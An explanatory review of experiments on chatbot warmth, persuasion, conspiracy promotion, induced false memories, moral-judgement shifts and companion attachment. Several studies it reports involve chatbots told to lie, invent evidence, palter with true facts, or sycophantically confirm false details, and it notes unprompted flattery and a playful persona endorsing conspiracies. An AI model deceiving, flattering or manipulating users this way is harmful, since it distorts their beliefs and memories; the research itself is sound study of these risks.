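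The other 57 people met chatbots with different levels of empathy. Cognitive empathy (working out what another person thinks or feels) raised trust by 0.5 points, while affective empathy (sharing the feeling) had no detectable effect. A chatbot that identifies what is bothering a user may therefore gain more trust than one that claims to be sad too. However, the instructions for cognitive empathy raised ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.8 points and ratings of its cognitive empathy by only 0.3, so it may have gained trust mainly by seeming capable.

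Kadambi and colleagues assigned each person either an impersonal topic (biology or US history) or a personal one (healthy living or relationships) to discuss with a chatbot. In the group that encountered different levels of warmth and competence, people who discussed personal topics found the chatbot more human-like (4.1 against 3.3) and felt closer to it (2.5 against 1.7), but did not trust it significantly more. Each side of this comparison had only about 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference in trust.

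### Human-like cues and the word "companion"

A name, a face or a chatty style can make a chatbot seem more human without making it seem more capable. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested such cues with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The most human-like version of the chatbot had a local first name and a human emoji, varied the speed of its replies, wrote informally, expressed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and kept mainly to facts.

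People rated the human-like version as more human, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but not as more intelligent or competent. It did not raise trust overall, either on a questionnaire or in a trust game, in which players decide how much money to entrust to a partner. Some designs raised trust in one country and lowered it in another. These national differences are less certain than the overall result, because only about 100 people per country used each version. The conversations avoided sensitive topics, which many people discuss with companions.

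The way a company describes its product can also influence users before they send their first message. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A comparison group saw no video.

In the first experiment, with 470 US adults, people who saw the companion video rated language models higher on mental abilities such as having intentions or remembering things, averaging 2.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.4 in the other groups. But they trusted the models' output less than people who saw the tool video did (4.3 compared with 4.8).

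The second experiment tested reliance with 604 new participants. Each answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, after reading a reply to each from an invented model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of its replies contradicted themselves, for example by stating that divers can visit a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there.

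| Video | Answers that matched Theta's |
|---|---|
| Companion | 76.6% |
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |

*Source: Chen and colleagues.*

These differences could easily be due to chance, so presenting language models as companions did not detectably increase reliance on them for facts. Contradictions mattered much more. Participants agreed with 85% of the consistent replies and 62% of the inconsistent ones, and those who had seen the machine video agreed with only 57% of the inconsistent ones.

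Thinking of a chatbot as a machine may therefore help people act on a flaw they can see. It would probably not protect them from a coherent falsehood, because participants agreed with Theta's wrong answers at least as often as with its right ones. The experiment also provides little evidence about attachment, since the videos described language models in general and no participant had a relationship with Theta.

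### The neutral assistant that persuaded most

Warmth can make a chatbot less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people in the UK about an invented city where experts recommended a budget to cover the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100, both before and after questioning an assistant based on GPT-5.4. The assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

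The assistant drew on the same arguments for every participant. A warm version added greetings, praise and emojis. A personalized version explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Other participants got both features or neither.

The neutral assistant without personal context reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal context alone weakened the effect by about 7 points. With both, the effect was about 4 points smaller than the neutral assistant's, a difference that could be due to chance.

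Yazan and colleagues suggest that people favour competence over friendliness when they want an accurate answer, as they would when judging a flood budget. Earlier research found that people with this goal are persuaded more by cold but competent sources than by warm but incompetent ones. This fits Kadambi and colleagues' finding that trust depends mainly on competence. Praise and personal references may also have looked like attempts to win participants over.

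The data do not confirm this explanation. Participants trusted the neutral version's competence most, rating it 5.1 out of 7 against 4.8 to 4.9 for the others, but the gap could be due to chance. Differences in length and readability may also have affected the results, because warmth and personal context no longer had clear separate effects once the researchers adjusted for length and readability. A preference for competence also doesn't explain why warmth and personal context were less of a disadvantage together than either was alone. The researchers suggest that personal references suit a friendly assistant but seem out of place in a neutral one.

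A typical companion is warm and often refers to the user's life, so it most resembles the version that combined warmth with personal context. According to the published estimates, adding warmth to an assistant that already used personal context made it about 4 points more persuasive. A difference this small could be due to chance in a sample of this size, but it gives no reason to expect warmth to weaken a companion's influence.

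The assistant's manner also made no detectable difference to people's decisions. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. The choices had no real-life consequences. The budget question had no correct answer, so the experiment measured persuasion and could not show whether warmth makes people accept something false.

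### Do people accept more wrong answers from a warm chatbot?

The same three researchers tested this directly in another experiment, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones, in either a neutral or a warm style. The warm answers had the same content as the neutral ones but opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

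People using the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often. The odds of agreement roughly doubled, so a person with an even chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would agree with the warm one about 67% of the time, though the data are reasonably consistent with any figure from 52% to 80%.

Yazan and colleagues think warmth influences people when they are uncertain, as they may be when an answer is wrong. Their results only partly support this, because the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large as the effect on agreement with wrong ones. The effect for right answers narrowly missed statistical significance, as did the effect across all answers. Warmth may make people readier to agree whether the chatbot is right or wrong.

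Participants' accuracy did not clearly fall on the questions that the chatbot got wrong. This is possible because each question had four options, and some people who rejected the neutral chatbot's wrong answer probably chose another wrong one.

Warmth did not detectably change how often people checked the answers either. Checking was mostly habitual, with 82 participants visiting ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots in general checked less and agreed more with wrong answers, but the researchers measured this trust after the task, which could have affected it.

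### An assistant that is always wrong

People who use the same companion every day have many chances to learn how reliable it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn this.

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and general knowledge, and stated how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right in some groups and always wrong in others. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

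| Participant's view before the last conversation | Feedback | Chatbot right four times | Chatbot wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

*Share of participants who adopted the chatbot's answer in the last conversation. Source: Jones and colleagues.*

Without feedback, being wrong four times in a row did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence. The participants in the bottom row had on average been 95% sure of a correct answer, yet almost half of them gave it up. (The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.)

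With feedback, people learned to follow the unreliable chatbot less, but they did not ignore it. Among those who were unsure, 61% adopted its answer, compared with the roughly 40% expected to switch by chance. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so their stated trust was again a poor guide to what they accepted. They also could not tell whether the chatbot was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

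Part of the chatbot's influence came from the conversation. Among participants who were sure of a correct answer, 42% gave it up after a conversation with the chatbot, compared with 17% when the chatbot displayed an answer without arguing for it. Fluent explanations may therefore do more than friendliness to make a false statement convincing.

In the last experiment, adults recruited online discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another person, without knowing which. Participants agreed with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with human advisors in 65%. When GPT-5 disagreed with a participant in the first conversation, it already changed their mind 83% of the time. People seem to start with high trust and lose it only when they learn of errors, so they may believe a companion without months of friendship.

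Jones and colleagues labelled flattery and attempts at rapport in the chatbot's messages, but did not vary its warmth. When the chatbot's first message included flattery, the odds that it persuaded the participant were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation. Personal questions and similar attempts at rapport were not reliably linked to persuasion.

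The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may partly have been a sign of conversations that were already going well. GPT-5 flattered in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5, and was still very persuasive, so flattery is clearly not necessary for persuasion. The Harborview experiment did assign praise and emojis at random, and they lowered persuasion unless the assistant also used personal context.

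### When warmth is likely to matter

Warmth probably has the most influence when users are unsure of the answer. Jones and colleagues found that people who were 90% sure of their answer resisted false arguments better than true ones, by about 17 percentage points. At 50% confidence, the difference was only about one point. Unsure people evidently could not use their own knowledge to tell true arguments from false ones, so a friendly manner could influence them more. None of these experiments varied warmth and uncertainty together, so the link between the two is an inference.

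The case that warmth affects belief more on personal topics is also indirect. If people prefer a competent source when they want accuracy, they may put more weight on friendliness when they want comfort. A user who asks whether their friends dislike them may want both accuracy and comfort. So far the evidence shows only that personal topics make people feel closer to a chatbot, and nobody in these experiments had to judge a false statement about their own life.

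Such statements are also difficult to check. A user will find out if a companion gets the date of an exam wrong, but they have no definitive way to check a claim that their sister resents them. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that a companion could keep making errors about matters like the sister's feelings for a long time without losing influence.

When a chatbot's claim can be checked, asking a second chatbot may help. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants were more accurate when they consulted other AI sources, while visits to ordinary web pages had no clear link to accuracy. This is a correlation, but it resembles the case of Allan Brooks, who escaped his delusion with help from Gemini. People may be less willing to get a second opinion on something they have told only their AI companion.

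### From a short experiment to a long relationship

In all these experiments, participants talked to an unfamiliar chatbot, and none of the experiments followed a relationship over weeks or months. The warm chatbots mostly offered praise, emojis and a friendly tone. A companion that remembers a user's bad week and asks about it later may have a much stronger effect. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial comes closer to these conditions.

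The neutral chatbots also came across as fairly warm, so they differed less from the warm ones than their name implies. On seven-point scales, people rated the neutral version's warmth at 4.8 in the fact-checking experiment and 4.5 in the Harborview experiment. Kadambi and colleagues found that trust hardly rose above a medium level of warmth. Weak effects in such comparisons may therefore mean that ordinary assistants are already warm enough to get most of the trust that warmth can bring, so they do not show that warmth is unimportant.

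Laboratory results could also exaggerate the danger. Students in an online experiment lose nothing by accepting a wrong answer about physics, but a person deciding whether to leave a job has good reason to think harder. The appeal of a warm manner may wear off, as people's politeness towards desktop computers seems to have done. Over several months, a user will see some of a companion's claims turn out to be false.

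But seeing a claim fail may not be enough. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the researchers' software gave feedback by simply displaying the correct answer. Companion users may instead get an explanation of what went wrong from the companion itself, as Micky Small did after the first failed meeting.

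## How far can a conversation with a chatbot change beliefs and memories?

A short chat can move an uncertain belief by about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, towards a falsehood as easily as towards the truth. Chatbots can also lead people to remember details they never saw or read. But in most of these experiments, the researchers had told the chatbot to persuade or mislead people, so the results are better evidence of what chatbots can do than of what an ordinary AI companion does by accident.

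### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true. The researchers kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75 out of 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory in a conversation of up to ten participant messages. In the first two experiments, its instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Arguing for a theory nearly always meant promoting a falsehood, since fact-checking software judged 91% of the theories false and only 2% true.

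| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief when it argued against | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

*Changes are in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Source: Costello and colleagues.*

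In the first two rows, the chatbot raised belief about as much as it lowered it. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, because the standard model still argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations. However, the largest changes were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

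Participants rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more. Costello and colleagues suggest that it seemed more collaborative because it supported an idea that participants already found partly credible, while the other chatbot had to challenge them. Sycophantic companions have the same advantage because they also support what users already believe.

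### What the correction achieved

After rating their belief again, the participants who had heard arguments for a theory learned that the chatbot might have misled them. A second chatbot, which had the full transcript, then rebutted the false claims one by one. One participant had started out 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

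On average, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, which left people 5.8 and 3.2 points below where they had started. People who had heard only the arguments against their theory ended 12 to 13 points below. Being misled and then corrected therefore seems to have left people believing the theory more than if they had heard only the truth.

The conditions for the correction were also unusually good. It came within minutes, and the researchers told people in a notice that some of the earlier statements were false. Some participants may also have lowered their ratings because they could tell what result the researchers wanted. The researchers did not measure belief again weeks later. According to Carnegie Mellon University, an earlier study by some of the same researchers found that a chatbot's arguments against conspiracy theories reduced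 belief in them by about 20% on average, and that the effect largely lasted two months. Nobody has shown whether false beliefs from a chatbot last as long.

The instruction to use only accurate claims cut the misleading chatbot's effect by roughly two-thirds but barely reduced the truthful chatbot's. In the January version of the paper, the model failed to argue for the conspiracy in about 15% of these conversations. It sometimes began by supporting the theory and ended by arguing against it as it listed accurate facts.

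Belief still rose by 4.6 points, partly because true statements can mislead too. A chatbot can mention that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens without saying that nothing connects the experiments to the theory under discussion. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and it is hard for a fact-checker to catch because each sentence is accurate.

Two other results are more encouraging. GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. When participants wrote mock social media posts, arguments against a theory made the posts much more accurate, while arguments for it had little effect. People may be more willing to consider a doubtful claim in private than to repeat it in public. That reluctance would offer less protection with companions, because those conversations are usually private.

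### Persuasion by volume

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science*, is the largest study of why chatbots persuade. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. The researchers then compared the participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

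A conversation with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the most persuasive of the main models, moved opinions by 11.8 percentage points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when it talked with people than when they only read a 200-word message from it. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers also tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values. Offering many facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the participant added only about 0.4 points on average, but the models had only details such as the participant's age, politics and stated reasons, much less than a companion chatbot may collect in a year.

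### Why false claims can work as well as true ones

A listener can rarely check one claim in a conversation before hearing the next. A specific figure or date sounds researched, and someone who doesn't know the subject can't tell an invented figure from a real one, so they treat each claim as a little more evidence.

Suppose someone thinks a theory is as likely to be true as false, and each claim they hear from a chatbot multiplies the odds by 1.2. After ten claims the odds are 1.2¹⁰, or about 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. If they recognize three of the claims as false and ignore them, the other seven still bring the probability to 78%. Their mistake is to treat the claims as a fair sample of the evidence, when the chatbot has picked only those that support one side. Real people are much harder to persuade than this, and some would stop trusting a chatbot altogether after catching it in three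 errors. But the example shows why a long list of claims can still persuade someone who rejects several of them.

False claims do not seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. In one part of the experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. It made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive than when it was told only to use facts and evidence. The researchers also found no link between the number of inaccurate claims and persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

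This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, in which a ban on false claims made the misleading chatbot considerably less persuasive. The difference in subject probably explains this. Most political positions have plenty of true facts in their favour, so a model gains little by inventing more, whereas a model arguing for a false conspiracy theory soon runs short of evidence if it cannot invent any. Other experiments also suggest that deception can make a model more persuasive. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), people changed their minds about misinformation more often after deceptive explanations than after honest ones.

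### More persuasive models were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. This version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

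In another test, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. For the openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning the same models on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and did not detectably affect persuasion. A company can therefore make a chatbot more accurate without making it less persuasive, but selecting only for persuasion may not improve accuracy.

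The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at first. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or roughly seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the study contained about one inaccurate claim.

Apart from the model instructed to fabricate, none of these chatbots were told to say anything untrue. They were trying to persuade, and as they made more claims, they also made false ones. The study is more relevant to companions than its political subject suggests, because a company might train a companion to be convincing for commercial reasons and end up with one that also makes false claims.

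### Small falsehoods that become memories

A chatbot can also change what people think they saw or read. People rebuild their memory of an event each time they recall it, filling the gaps with expectations and things they have heard since. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed decades ago that the wording of a question can alter what witnesses remember, and she helped run two experiments that extended this work to chatbots.

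In the more recent study, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people each read one article, about an election in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. After a short unrelated task, the researchers divided them into five groups of 36. One group did nothing further before the test. Two groups read a summary by GPT-4o, which was honest for one group and included some false points for the other. The last two groups discussed the article with GPT-4o, which was honest with one group and misleading with the other. Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article. Five of the questions were about false points.

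People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories, remembered the fewest true points, and were the least confident in their memories. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, adds that the misleading summary raised false memories only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. An unsigned blog post, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, puts the rate of false memories with the misleading chatbot at 2.92 times that of the group that did nothing, a figure to treat with caution given its source.

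The same post describes how the chatbot introduced a falsehood about security grants for small shops. The chatbot mentioned rumours that the grants were a pretext for surveillance, then immediately asked what the participant thought about balancing security and privacy. Anyone who answers that question moves on without examining the claim.

Some of these errors may not be memories in the usual sense. Someone who trusts the chatbot could reason that the article must have contained the point and that they had missed it. The test would count this as a false memory even if the person did not remember reading the point.

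The earlier experiment, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reports full rates. In it, 200 people watched a silent video of a shop robbery. Some then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, from a written survey, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a chatbot that used a language model to comment on each answer. One misleading question asked whether there was a security camera where the robbers dropped off the car, although they had arrived on foot. The researchers had told the language-model chatbot to agree with participants, so if someone said yes to the camera, it praised their attention to detail and speculated about what the footage might show.

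| How people answered the questions | False memories straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed with them | 36.4% | 36.8% |

*Average share of the five false details that people remembered as real. Source: Chan and colleagues.*

The scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more false memories than the survey, so talking to a machine was not the main cause. Agreement and elaboration added about 10 points. The false memories lasted the week, but the other groups developed more of them as their own memories faded, which narrowed the gap between the top and bottom rows from 26 points to 16.

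### When a companion retells the user's own past

A companion that remembers its user will often bring up the past, and it may get details wrong. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's stored memories, found that the system had much more control than the user over what it stored. Suppose a woman mentions that her father missed her school play, and the app's summary records that he was often absent. Months later the companion asks how it felt to grow up with a father who was never there. Like the question about shop security, this one treats a false claim as settled and leaves her to describe only her feelings about it. As she answers, she may recall other times he was away and forget the times he came.

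Older research suggests that people can acquire false memories of their own lives. Chan and colleagues cite a combined analysis of eight studies in which researchers suggested to 423 participants that they had experienced an event that never happened. About 30% formed a false memory of the event. The figure was 46% when the researchers included details from the person's life, asked the person to imagine the event, and showed no photograph of it. A companion chatbot has personal details about the user in its notes, and imagining scenes together is a large part of role-play.

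Falsehoods can also start with the user, as in the earlier example of the brother's wedding that nobody had described. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, includes questions based on false memories like this one to check whether an assistant will confirm them or add to them, much as the agreeable chatbot did with the robbers' car.

The problem is especially delicate when the memory is of someone who has died. *Remember You* (2026) examines how people use chatbots modelled on the dead to reconstruct their memories of them. People naturally reinterpret the past to make it more coherent, and many would be comforted if a chatbot modelled on their dead father apologized to them. But the real father can no longer say what happened, and the invented apology may become part of how his children remember him.

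No experiment has yet tested whether a companion changes its user's memories of their own life. People might resist false suggestions about their own lives better than false suggestions about an article they read once for a study. They can also sometimes check their memories with a sibling, or against an old diary or the chat log, which may record what they wrote at the time more accurately than their memory or the companion's summary.

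### Moral judgements

In Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 young adults in Hong Kong judged eight mildly immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They rated each act from 1 (not immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the act again. In half the conversations, the chatbot tried to change their judgement, arguing for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. In the other half, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

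Among the 47 people who answered again about two weeks later, average ratings of the acts on which the chatbot had urged leniency fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and 6.8 at the follow-up. Urging strictness had a larger effect, raising ratings from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, but that result comes from only 26 people. Ratings after neutral conversations hardly changed. According to the paper, the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings could easily be due to chance, so it is safer to say only that the effects lasted.

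The design leaves other explanations open. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that rule out the tendency of extreme ratings to drift towards the middle of the scale when people repeat them, which is the direction the chatbot always pushed. The comparison conversations are a harder problem because they had nothing to do with morality. Thinking about nepotism for five minutes, even with a neutral partner, might also have softened some judgements.

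The researchers conclude that participants did not notice the influence, because participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and equally convincing. This is suggestive, but people can notice an attempt to persuade them without disliking it, and the study does not report asking participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers was small and inconsistent, so a change in people's judgments may not change how they treat anyone.

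A more lenient view of nepotism is a moral judgment rather than a false belief, so the study cannot show that people accept falsehoods. It still matters for companions because users ask them for moral judgments, such as whether a friend behaved badly or a partner deserves another chance. Five minutes of conversation may be enough to change a user's view on such a question, and fact-checking could not establish which view was right.

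### Accidental falsehoods

Users see a chatbot's words but not its instructions, so a false claim made in error should be about as believable as one a researcher ordered, if the wording and context are the same. To that extent, the experiments apply to ordinary companion chatbots.

But hallucinations are usually scattered, whereas a chatbot instructed to promote a conspiracy theory makes claim after claim in support of it and answers every doubt. A companion might invent a film's release date on Monday and a side effect of a medicine on Thursday, but these two errors don't support a common conclusion. The 12-point shift came from a sustained argument, so a single mistake shouldn't be expected to have the same effect.

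Sycophancy is closer to deliberate persuasion because its errors lean towards what the user already believes. The best comparison is probably the chatbot in the robbery experiment, which was instructed to agree with participants and praise them. Some companions behave this way without such instructions, although in the experiment the researchers supplied the misleading questions.

A few studies have observed chatbots that were not told to mislead. In one, *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 28 people watched a 36-second video of a robbery, then wrote a witness statement with help from either an ordinary GPT chatbot or one that followed a standard protocol for interviewing witnesses. Some users of the ordinary chatbot asked it to supply details they might have missed, which it could not know. The ordinary chatbot's users also judged the intruder more harshly than the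 other group did. The study had few participants and no group that wrote without AI, so it cannot show whether the ordinary chatbot distorted memories or the protocol protected them.

An ordinary chatbot's persona also affects how often it supports false beliefs. Kate FitzGerald of Queensland University of Technology asked several chatbots about conspiracy theories without telling them to argue for anything. They firmly opposed theories with racist or antisemitic elements. The worst performer was the "Fun Mode" of xAI's Grok, which called conspiracy theories "a more entertaining answer" and offered to make pictures of them. The models are now old, but the result suggests that a playful persona can make a chatbot less factual even when its developer does not intend to deceive anyone.

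As in the experiments on warmth, the participants were talking to an unfamiliar chatbot, and months of familiarity could make a companion's errors either more or less convincing. A clearer difference is that participants in the conspiracy experiments got a prompt rebuttal, because the researchers knew that the chatbot had misled them. When a companion makes a mistake about a user's childhood, nobody else may know that it needs correcting.

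## Does emotional dependence make a false statement more dangerous?

Suppose an AI companion tells a man that his employer can't dismiss him for missing a week of work. If he is trying the app for the first time, he might look this up. If he talks to the companion every night, he might not think to check, might have no colleague to ask, and might find it painful to doubt something that comforts him. He may also be more likely to stay home because of what it told him.

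No published study appears to have directly tested whether people attached to a companion accept more of its false statements. Researchers have tested parts of the question, but mostly without checking whether the chatbot's statements were true.

| How dependence could add to the harm | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| The user checks less | Almost nothing in people attached to a companion |
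| The user has fewer people to ask | Lonely people use companions more, but a friendlier chatbot did not make people more isolated over a month |
| Doubt costs the user more | Users grieve when a companion changes, which is not the same as doubting it |
| The user acts on more of what it says | A randomized trial found a small rise in a score that partly measures acting on advice |

Attachment also differs from trust. A woman can love her brother and ignore his advice about money. *Generative Confidants* (2026) recommends that researchers measure the two separately, partly because lonely people seem to be both more attached and more trusting. So if lonely users believe their companions more, their attachment may not be the reason.

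### A dial for friendliness

The best evidence comes from the two trials by Kirk and colleagues, who wanted to vary how hard a chatbot tried to build a bond while changing as little else as possible. A system prompt would not have done this reliably, because users can persuade a chatbot to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking.

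The researchers used a steering vector instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. From about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one, the researchers trained a second list, *v*, that pushes these numbers towards the first kind of reply. During the trials, their software added a multiple of *v* at one layer of a Llama model:

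steered numbers = original numbers + λ × *v*

The multiplier λ controls the model's style. At 0 the model is unchanged, at −1 it is cold and formal, and at +1 it jokes, shares feelings and claims to have lived experiences. Requests for a different style hardly affected the steered model, even at stronger settings than the trials used.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up and 1,820 finished. They talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five settings from −1 to +1, a subject (their own wellbeing or UK policy), and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

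### What four weeks of conversation changed

Every Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Those with a relationship-seeking chatbot rated their sadness 6.0 points higher on a 100-point scale than those with a relationship-avoiding one. The other results varied widely.

| What participants reported | Effect of a relationship-seeking chatbot | Effect of emotional topics |
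|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Seeing the chatbot as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Finding the chatbot helpful | +0.2 | −4.3 |

*Differences in points on scales from 0 to 100. The first column compares relationship-seeking with relationship-avoiding chatbots, the second compares emotional with political topics. The effect of +0.2 could easily be due to chance. Source: Kirk and colleagues.*

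The first column compares friendly chatbots with deliberately cold ones. Few people would choose a companion that avoids forming a relationship, so the difference between two products that people really use is probably smaller.

Attachment peaked at a friendliness setting of 0.5 and was lower at 1, perhaps because people found the strongest version off-putting. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 would be at about 0.3 on the same scale, fairly close to the peak.

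Attachment also grew while the relationship-seeking chatbots became less enjoyable relative to the cold ones. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Meanwhile, sadness at parting rose, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot.

Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with early dependence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern. When the chatbot was both relationship-seeking and used for emotional conversations, the figure was one in 11. These participants were not addicts, and chance alone would put some people in this group because the classification depends on whether a few ratings rose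 or fell over a month.

The researchers also gave people the option of staying a little longer to say goodbye to the chatbot. After four weeks, 44% did so, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the four-week or single-session trial, so this comparison is weaker than the comparisons within each trial. Relationship-seeking chatbots did not get significantly more goodbyes overall than cold ones.

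After a month of conversations, the researchers found no detectable difference in anxiety, depression, wellbeing, loneliness or social connection between people who used relationship-seeking chatbots and people who used cold ones. People felt a little better straight after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. Those who discussed their emotions ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did no worse than people who had only one session, so Kirk and colleagues suspect they more likely missed out on a benefit than were directly harmed.

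### Does a user who is attached act on more?

The reliance score comes closest to measuring the danger of a false statement, but it averages answers to two questions, whether participants wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. The 2.7-point rise could therefore come largely from people wanting to talk more. Even if they did act on more advice, the trial did not test whether the advice was wrong, and following good advice is a benefit.

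The larger effect of emotional topics is also hard to interpret, because a conversation about poor sleep usually ends with something to try that night, while a debate about national policy gives a person little to act on. This probably explains part of the 8.6-point gap. But the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, which suggests that people also came to rely more on a chatbot that knew about their troubles.

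Two other results are closer to a test of belief. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions, those with a relationship-seeking chatbot still rated it 13.2 points more personalized. Its friendly manner apparently gave some of them a mistaken impression of how well it knew them. Repeated exposure to a relationship-seeking chatbot also raised belief that AI systems are actually conscious by 4.9 points, while a single session had no detectable effect a month later. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious, and the increase cannot count as accepting a falsehood because nobody can yet prove that AI is not conscious. But it shows that people's beliefs about AI in general can shift over the weeks they spend getting to know one chatbot.

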